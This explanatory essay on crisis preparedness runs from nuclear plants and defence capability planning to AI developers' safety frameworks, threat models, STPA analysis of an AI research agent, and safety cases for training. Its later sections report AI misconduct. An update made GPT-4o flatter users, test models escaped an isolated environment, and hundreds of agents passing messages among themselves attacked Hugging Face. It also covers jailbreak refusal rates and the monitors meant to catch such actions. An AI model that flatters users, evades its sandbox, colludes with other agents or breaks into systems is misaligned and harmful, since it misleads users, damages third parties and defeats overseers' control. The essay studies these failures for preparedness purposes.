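### What operators need to know anyway

Operators can follow symptoms only if their instruments measure them. Three Mile Island had thermometers above the fuel, but the computer printed question marks for readings above about 370 °C. Technicians measured some far higher temperatures by hand, and their superiors did not believe the readings. Plants later added instruments that show the margin below boiling and the water level in the reactor. At Fukushima, workers carried in car batteries to revive instruments that had lost power. Unit 1's water gauge then showed water above the fuel when the fuel was already exposed. One of the main jobs of FLEX generators is to recharge a plant's batteries, which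 would keep the instruments powered but would not correct a gauge with a plausible but wrong reading.

Acting early can also rule out other options. To make the batteries last until a portable generator is ready, the crew has to disconnect some equipment, and Hunter notes that this could prevent the crew from restarting the main diesels. Operators must therefore forecast quite soon whether the power will be out for a long time, though they don't need to know why it failed. Hunter assumed a 1 in 100 chance that they would fail to declare a long outage when they should.

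To act before they know the cause, operators above all need to know the safe state in advance. Engineers agree on the safe state of a reactor: the chain reaction has stopped, water covers the fuel, heat is flowing out and the building is sealed. Because this state is the same after a flood, a fire or a stuck valve, they can spend years working out how to reach it. On a power grid, the right response depends more on the cause. In Spain's 2025 blackout, the problem was excess voltage, and the standard remedy for a power shortage was the wrong response. People may not have agreed on a safe state for an AI agent that other services depend on. Its operators could then see that something is wrong and still not know whether to switch it off.

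## Preparing capabilities that serve many scenarios

A portable pump is useful after a flood, a fire or an earthquake, so a nuclear plant can buy one without deciding which of them is most likely. Capability-based planning applies this reasoning to an army or a government. Planners ask what the organisation must be able to do across a range of scenarios, then fund the abilities needed in many of them or in the worst ones. Because budgets are limited, they must also decide what the organisation will do without.

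### From two wars to many

From the 1960s, American defence planners mostly sized their forces against one or two detailed scenarios. In the 2002 RAND study *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis calls this a trick that worked for decades. The Soviet Union posed so many kinds of threat, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, that forces built to fight it could do most other things too. After it collapsed, planners prepared instead for two wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and assumed larger enemy forces than either country seemed likely to have. Davis thought the United States did need a large force, but mainly because it had so many different commitments around the world.

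Relying on a few scenarios also helped each armed service defend its budget. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) describes services using the scenarios to protect existing units and to argue for particular ships or aircraft. Analysts often tested options against only the most demanding war, assuming that less demanding wars mattered less.

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. Officials had largely finished the report before the attacks of September 11. They wanted planners to focus more on how an enemy might fight and less on who it would be or where the war would happen. Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. The National Research Council still used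 his definition in 2005 because the government had no official one.

### One requirement, from scenario to budget

Davis worked through an example that shows how planners can get from a list of scenarios to something they can buy.

1. List the scenarios. His list had 15, from an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to an attack on Latin American drug lords. Each was only a line long, because the aim at this stage was to widen the planners' view.

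2. Pick the tasks that need attention from the top. Davis left out most of what the forces must do, because the services would see to it anyway. Nobody has to remind the air force to win control of the air. He chose seven difficult operations, and the first was to stop an invading army quickly.

3. Set a measure. Davis proposed stopping the army within 100 kilometres, which would matter in a country as small as Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have between one day and two and a half.

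4. Vary the circumstances. In one favourable case, the army advances 35 kilometres a day and halts after losing 1,000 armoured vehicles. Its air defences keep American aircraft away for a day. After that, 100 aircraft destroy four vehicles each per day, or 400 in all, and need two and a half days to destroy 1,000. The army therefore advances for three and a half days and covers about 120 kilometres. Reinforcements of 12 aircraft a day cut this to about 105, close to the target. If the army moves twice as fast, it gets more than 200 kilometres.

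5. Find the weak component. The aircraft can't do this unless commanders can direct several services together from the first day. Davis reports that the obstacles were mostly organisational, which pointed to a joint headquarters that already exists when a war begins.

6. Compare it with other uses of the money. Davis scored options from 0 to 10 on their value in two classes of conflict, on managing the force, and on reassuring allies and deterring enemies, then took a weighted average. His figures are illustrative. The last column below adds the gain over the existing force, which scores 5, for each billion dollars spent.

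| Option | Score | Extra cost | Gain per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guided bombs | 6.2 | $0.05 billion | 24 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | $0.25 billion | 7.2 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | $0.30 billion | 7.0 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 6.2 | $0.60 billion | 2.0 |
| Larger command and surveillance package | 7.0 | $2.00 billion | 1.0 |

The headquarters comes second, although two of the other options score higher and the brigades offer nearly as much value for money. Davis noted that the bombs and the headquarters would probably still rank high if many of the assumptions changed.

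The Pentagon did order standing joint headquarters in its 2001 review, and one of its commands had a team by February 2002. Davis published his example after the order, so it explains the reasoning behind the decision but does not show that the method produced it.

Planners can miss a needed capability when they reduce a list of scenarios to a shorter list of operations. One of Davis's 15 scenarios was an American invasion of a hostile state to change its regime, which happened in Iraq the following year. None of his seven operations was to keep order in the country afterwards. The nearest was to stop mass killing in a small conflict. Davis offered the operations only as an illustration, but they had the same gap as the plan for the Iraq invasion. Planners could check for such gaps by asking, for each scenario, which capabilities would deal with its last stage as well as its first.

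### Homeland security and the British assessment

The Department of Homeland Security borrowed the method from the Pentagon when it turned the 15 national planning scenarios into capabilities. The final version of the department's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) had 37 entries. The list set levels of capability for states and cities to build and maintain, so they could compare what they had with what a major disaster would require.

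According to *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), a report by the American research organisation CNA, a 2011 presidential directive called for preparation against all hazards and for a new National Preparedness Goal, which replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities". A conversion table, *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities*, assigns each of the 37 old capabilities to exactly one new one, although a few fitted none neatly or fitted several. A state that had measured itself against the old list might therefore have struggled to tell whether it had improved.

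Britain assesses its capabilities separately from its risks. In the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, officials reviewed 23 response capabilities across government, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the assessment. The UK Government (2026) reports that departments are dealing with the "systemic findings", but it has not described them. Councils and emergency services are going through a parallel local assessment, which began in September 2024 with a pilot on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. Later rounds covered subjects such as floods, fuel shortages and excess deaths. The government says the local results have exposed gaps between national and local planning.

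This partly addresses Hallett's complaint that officials gave too little thought to what the country could do. But in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* she asked for challenge teams from outside the civil service and an independent statutory body to judge how prepared the country is. The government placed its team in the Government Office for Science and chose panels of outside experts instead of a statutory body. The UK Government (2025) argued that it must keep responsibility for its own plans. It also conceded that it had no common way of measuring national resilience, so even officials who know all the findings can't easily say how much more resilient the country has become.

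### Choosing a plan without trusting a forecast

Planners who have identified useful capabilities still have to choose between preparing very well for one future and fairly well for several. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described in a 2003 RAND book, is a method for making that choice. Analysts use a computer model to test each of a few candidate plans in many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which the favoured plan does badly. They then revise or replace the plan and test again.

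One common measure is regret, the best result available in a given future minus the result of the chosen plan. Suppose a health ministry can afford one of three plans, and its analysts have estimated the benefit of each in points. The regret is in brackets.

| Plan | Influenza pandemic | Coronavirus pandemic | Some other disease | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza plan | 100 (0) | 10 (90) | 10 (45) | 90 |
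| Coronavirus plan | 10 (90) | 100 (0) | 10 (45) | 90 |
| General plan | 70 (30) | 60 (40) | 55 (0) | 40 |

If the other disease arrives, for example, the general plan gives the best available result, 55, and the influenza plan gives 10, so the influenza plan's regret is 55 − 10 = 45. A ministry that wants to limit its largest regret chooses the general plan, even though a specialised plan does much better in each of the first two futures.

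The ministry might prefer the highest average benefit instead, and then probabilities matter. Call the probability of influenza p, and split the rest equally between the other two futures. The influenza plan has an expected benefit of

100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

The general plan's benefit outside influenza averages (60 + 55)/2 = 57.5, so its expected benefit is

70p + 57.5(1 − p) = 57.5 + 12.5p

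The influenza plan has the higher average score only if 77.5p is greater than 47.5, which means a p above about 61 per cent. Influenza could be the most likely future and still fall below that threshold. If p were 45 per cent, influenza would be more likely than either alternative, but the influenza plan would average about 50 points and the general plan about 63.

The calculation also means that officials do not need to agree on whether the chance of influenza is 30 or 50 per cent, because both figures are below 61 per cent and lead to the same choice.

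The result depends heavily on how good the general plan is. If it delivered only 45, 40 and 35 points, it would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 60, but the influenza plan would have the higher expected benefit once influenza's probability passed one in three. Analysts often have a better idea of how a specialised plan would perform in its own scenario than of how a general one would perform in an unfamiliar one, so an optimistic guess about the general plan can determine which plan is chosen.

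### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied the approach to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They argue that governments cannot confidently rank AI dangers by likelihood, because experts' estimates of when AI will reach particular abilities differ enormously. It is easier to work out what a given crisis would require. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the copies down.

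The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological harm and cyberattacks. To avoid a lopsided list, they picked three two-way distinctions for each class and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, they distinguished between intended and unintended harm, between a capability held by a few and one that is widespread, and between AI acting alone and AI that needs human approval. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they took the most severe. The design calls for 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

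They defined a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system, and listed 65 of them. For each scenario, the raters asked:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it?
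- How much would it change the outcome, on a scale of three?
- How much harm would using it do, also on a scale of three?

The raters also had to decide when in the scenario the government would act. They chose the earliest moment when the need existed, a well-meaning government would recognise it, and the measure could still reach its target. The timing matters because containment that works on the first day may be useless a week later.

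Mengesha and colleagues then applied five rules for choosing capabilities. The broadest counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe harm. The others count only the scenarios in which it is decisive, has no harmful side effects, or is irreplaceable, or only the most severe scenarios in which it is irreplaceable. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under every rule except the one that counts decisive effects. Under that rule, containing the deployment of a system ranked highest, at 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent.

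If the agreement between rules is reliable, a government could start on coordination before it has decided how much risk to accept. The researchers suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist, both of which take few resources. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five rules use the same ratings and four of them set the same minimum for effectiveness, and raising that minimum changed the order.

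The rating instructions may also have inflated the scores for coordination. Raters assumed that any capabilities needed after the one being rated were already in place, so a body that coordinates the response got credit for working with containment tools that a real government may not have. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, by contrast, kept asking for tools that did not exist.

According to the findings on preparation, governments could improvise some of the response to biological and cyber crises with existing institutions, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were irreplaceable, so a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none. This weakens the usual case for general capabilities, which assumes that each one is useful by itself.

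Mengesha and colleagues present these results mainly as a demonstration. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, without a panel of outside experts. Their ratings of capabilities that no government has ever used are informed guesses. Other researchers would have chosen different threats and distinctions. The method also covers only what governments would need, so each country would still have to check what it has and decide when to start spending. Rating everything properly would take thousands of judgments, so the researchers experimented with language models as raters. They say those ratings would first need checking against experts' judgment.

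### Generic lists, shared responsibility and hidden scenarios

USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) calls the Pentagon's approach "intellectually lazy" because planners stopped studying real adversaries and prepared instead for an abstract set of enemy capabilities. Some official wording supports this criticism. The Department of Defense's *List of Joint Capability Area* defines its first entry, force support, as the ability to "establish, develop, maintain and manage a mission ready Total Force". That definition is too broad to help planners choose between two purchases, and almost any army would meet it.

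Davis had rejected the contrast with threat-based planning in 2002, writing that capability-based planners also worry about threats and that the mistake they were correcting was fixation on one or two scenarios. He also thought planners needed concrete scenarios to generate good ideas. His own example, "stop an army within 100 kilometres", avoids the criticism because it names a task, a measure and conditions under which the forces might fail. The broadest headings on the DHS list, such as "planning", lack these details. How specific the method is depends on the people applying it, and organisations have reason to prefer vague headings because these can cover whatever they already own.

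The objection about weak accountability is harder to answer. According to *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a 2005 US government fact sheet, the national task list covered what responders must do and left states and cities to decide who would do it. That flexibility is sensible, since a small town should not run its own mass vaccination programme if a neighbouring city can help. But when every level of government shares responsibility for a capability, each may assume that another has it. Something similar happened with the evacuation buses in New Orleans.

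Britain gives each risk a lead department, which the government says provides a clear line of accountability. Hallett recommended abolishing this arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of them. The government kept the lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a leadership role alongside them. A UK parliamentary committee has since found "a distinct lack of clarity" over which departments are responsible for which parts of national security. The gap is even clearer for AI, because Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out which capabilities the government as a whole would need.

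Capability planning still tends to depend on scenarios. The American capabilities came from 15 scenarios, and the British assessment measures its 23 capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios that Hallett wanted officials to rely on less. Even a method without probabilities gives some futures more influence than others, because planners choose which ones to include. In the health ministry example, suppose somebody adds a fourth future in which the influenza plan yields 100 points, the coronavirus plan 10 and the general plan 5. The general plan's largest regret rises from 40 to 95, so a ministry that follows the regret rule now rejects it, however unlikely the new future is.

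Mengesha and colleagues accept that when scenarios are left unweighted, the make-up of the list acts as the weighting, and that adding weights brings back the forecasting problem they wanted to avoid. They propose publishing the distinctions used to build the list, so that others can see what it leaves out, and revising it at agreed signposts. They warn that the American planning scenarios, a list from the mid-2000s, went on shaping capabilities long after the threats had changed. The National Research Council recommended also varying the conditions within each scenario, such as the warning time or the quality of allies, which makes a plan less dependent on any one version of events.

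The British government is reviewing its risk assessment to consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. For now, its capabilities assessment is better suited to checking whether the country has enough of the 23 listed capabilities for the worst case officials have described than to identifying unlisted capabilities that a different emergency would need.

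## How AI developers choose dangers to test for before deployment

AI developers plan around the capabilities of the system they are building, whereas capability-based planners plan around those their own organisation needs. Developers want to know when the system could first help cause a disaster, so they name a harm, describe how an AI model might bring it about, decide how capable the model would have to be, and test for that capability before release. If the model has it, they must add safeguards.

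Developers publish their rules for choosing which dangers to test for in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems.

### One threat model from start to finish

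OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks is the easiest to follow from beginning to end, because in 2026 one of the company's models met its most serious condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company regularly tests for a danger only if it meets five criteria: someone can describe how AI would cause the harm, the harm would be severe, tests can measure the ability behind it, people could not do the same thing with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. Three dangers qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

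In the cyber case, the danger is that a model could, by itself, find unknown software flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into a working attack. This takes rare skill, so such a model could let one person attack military or industrial systems. The model could also attack OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI set two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck to attacks on a larger scale, for instance by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI had not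 yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for Critical, so it promised to halt development until it had.

The first warning came on 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After early tests of Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began automatically monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. By contrast, TEPCO kept using its old tsunami height estimate in 2008 while experts studied the new one.

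OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the results of further tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. It might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated it Critical on 1 September.

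The company then had to guard against malicious users directing the model to attack something and against the model doing so by itself. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters, and limited the most advanced uses to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once, which is partly why the other protections exist. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting through at least once.

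To see what the model might do by itself, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Without the safeguards that protect the public version, Sol tried to break in in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Even with no failures in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which matters for a model that millions of people use. So OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rule for the most serious alerts in the company's research systems: if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

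OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold, defined in 2025, had made the company stop some of its work and investigate. It deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The threshold also did not specify what would be enough to carry on. OpenAI wrote that standard in August and decided that Astra met it. An internal group advises on such decisions, the company's leaders make them, and a committee of its board oversees them.

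### Which dangers get onto the list

Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical, because a threshold that nobody can test for is useless. But it excludes the dangers that people understand least, much as British officials left risks off their register when they lacked evidence. OpenAI keeps a second list for some of these, including models that deliberately do badly in tests, undermine their own safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. Staff study these dangers but do not have to measure them before every release. Persuasion is on neither list, and OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will deal with it through rules on how people may use its products.

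Laws now determine some of these choices. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, and a model that evades its developer's control. SB 53 does not require developers to write scenarios, but the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does. Signatories must write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, although they may decide how many and in how much detail. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological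 and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, follows the European list. Anthropic instead presents its threat models in periodic risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The last column of the table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

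| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Anthropic, August 2026 report | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Under study | Yes, mostly exploratory | Yes | Exploratory |
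| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, exploratory | No | Yes |

Biological and chemical weapons and faster AI research appear in every column, but the developers differ on most of the other dangers. A "no" means that the company has not built this part of its published risk assessment around that danger. The company may still be concerned about it. The three threat models in Anthropic's report, for example, are not a complete list of its concerns.

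OpenAI's two documents also define disaster on very different scales. Its governance framework uses a figure of $1 billion, less than a hundredth of the hundreds of billions in its preparedness framework. Yet for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the governance framework's upper two levels repeat the preparedness framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI has accepted a much lower definition of disaster without lowering the level of ability at which its strongest safeguards begin. This would be harmless if a model just below High could not help somebody kill even 50 people, but that claim would need its own evidence. OpenAI does point out that its other safeguards cover many smaller harms.

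### Starting from who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation, rail and defence, is another way to find dangers. Analysts still begin with outcomes they want to avoid, but they define these broadly and do not start from what the AI can do. They map who controls what in the whole system, including people, and ask how each control could go wrong. They do not assume that a part must break, because accidents can also happen when every part works as designed.

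*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Other models and human auditors check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut it down. The analysis covers the shutdown.

1. Define the loss. The company does not want to lose its secret code. The hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, so the system must prevent the agent from doing that.

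2. Draw the control loop. The developers give a command, to shut down, and the agent is what they control. Monitoring tells them how the agent is behaving, and they decide on that basis whether to give the command.

3. Ask four questions about the command. What if the team does not give it while the agent is stealing code? What if the team gives it when nothing has happened? What if it comes too late? What if the agent stays off for longer than necessary? The second and fourth mistakes cost research time, while the other two could cost the company its code.

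4. Work out how each mistake could come about. Take the late shutdown. The team detects an attempted theft, but the agent is in the middle of an urgent project. The team convinces itself that the agent can safely finish under closer watch. Security staff object but lack the authority to insist, and managers underestimate what the code is worth. The agent succeeds, and it becomes easier to override the rule next time.

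This weakness is in the company's procedures, so no test of the model's abilities could have revealed it. Managers could fix it by letting security staff shut the agent down without permission, or by making the shutdown automatic unless somebody shows in time that the alert was false.

The method takes work. The analysis has at least 24 numbered commands, and asking four questions about each means nearly a hundred questions before anyone starts on the causes. Mylius replies that companies can begin with their worst hazards, and cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that the analysis would probably have prevented.

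The evidence that STPA finds dangers that other methods miss is weaker. Mylius compared the results with an outline of a safety argument that was not meant to be complete, and did not ask a second group to look for dangers without STPA. The analysis also took the theft of code from an existing threat model, so it found new ways a known harm could happen. Mylius recommends STPA as a check on thresholds and tests, and does not propose dropping them.

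### Whether a threshold is a prediction

Critics of the frameworks say that developers are repeating an old mistake by preparing only for the events they have predicted. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) treated unknown risks as a category of their own and included a process for finding them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects to the removal of this category. Under the new version, the company adds a danger once somebody has identified it, which the commentary says defeats the category's purpose of preparing before anybody knew what the danger was.

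Defenders reply that a threshold commits a company to a set response if a model reaches a certain capability, whenever that happens. Experts who disagree about the date can still agree on the response. Astra supports this argument. In April 2025 nobody could have described that model or said when it would exist, yet the Critical definition applied to it unchanged 16 months later.

I would put the reply this way: a threshold does not predict when, but it does predict which ability will be dangerous and how.

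The status trees in a nuclear control room avoid this second kind of prediction because they track six safety functions, and almost every way of melting the fuel disables at least one of them. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. A capability threshold is therefore triggered by what testers observe, like a symptom-based procedure, but it covers only the dangers its developers predicted, like an event-based one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed the limits of this coverage, since OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time. Two weeks before it released Astra, the company conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

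Other critics doubt that the promises are binding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary from 2025, praises the new version for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models inside the company. But it says the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment.

Anthropic's policy has drawn a similar complaint. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) replaced this with a third version in February. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that an unconditional promise had become conditional on what other companies do. One reason for such a condition is that a company that stops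 alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. But the condition also makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company will do, which makes the plan less useful to them.

In August, OpenAI held back some of its training, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies were dealing with different models and incidents, so their different conclusions do not show that either was wrong.

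### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy provides for outsiders to review its risk reports. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. METR had already reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, using a copy without the public version's redactions (METR, 2026).

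In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

METR's reason matters more than its verdict because the developer is working to remove the limits on the model's abilities, whereas a reactor's sea wall will still be there next year. In assumption-based planning, "the model is not capable enough" is an important assumption that the developer expects to fail, and the developer's safeguards are the hedge against that failure.

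### Safety cases before training

A developer that tests for a dangerous ability usually carries on unless a result gives it a reason to stop. A safety case instead requires the developer to first present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind's framework already called for a safety case before the general release of a model that reached a threshold, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*.

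On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the idea to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour harder to foresee than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

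Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the rules, which OpenAI is still putting into practice. The argument has to cover three things:

- Training must not teach the model to misbehave. Staff check the data and the grading, and look for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them.
- The closed environment in which the model runs must hold. Teams keep attacking it to find weaknesses, and store records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
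- Monitors must catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause would prevent the late shutdown in Mylius's example, since nobody would need the courage to interrupt an urgent project. The company also needs a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

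Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A dissenter at OpenAI therefore needs to persuade only one of several reviewers, whereas the staff officers who foresaw disorder in Iraq had to persuade a single commander, who kept his plan. But the dissenter has no veto, and everyone who does works for the company that wants the model finished.

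## AI incidents that the threat models missed

OpenAI proposed those rules for training at the end of a summer in which AI models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Developers' threat models mostly describe malicious users misusing a capable model after its release. These break-ins happened earlier, during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of how well their models could hack. The year before, OpenAI's tests had also missed a milder problem, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

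### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good answers. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

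OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and staff also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. Other tests covered mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved, and a small group of users tried it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

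OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked good alone. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal this because it also measured what users liked. It had the same weakness as the training it was meant to check, much as River Bend's five portable generators shared one purchasing mistake.

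Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but its scores were good and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Planning failed twice, because nobody had turned a known danger into a test and managers had no agreed way to weigh the testers' weak warning against the scores.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI staff could see from early use that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also admitted that "our evals won't catch everything" and that it would sometimes learn of problems from real use. Discovering a problem after release is tolerable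 when a company can reverse it in a day, as with flattery, but not when the problem is a break-in.

### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards used in customers' versions to see what the models could do without them. For safety, it ran the models in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, though they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

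The models got around these restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for a way to pass the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. This fits the definition of an AI control incident, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI had set limits meant to keep them off the internet.

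Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's response and remedies, so what is known about those comes from the company.

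That account, a technical report that OpenAI published in August, lists several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and some forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know what these messages meant |
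| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the package service crash, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | Staff took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
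| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet by another route and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread their instruments, OpenAI's responders on 27 June had correctly identified where the activity came from, but they had no agreed view of how serious it was. Odd behaviour is normal in a test that asks a model to hack, so a responder could easily take the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause or end the work.

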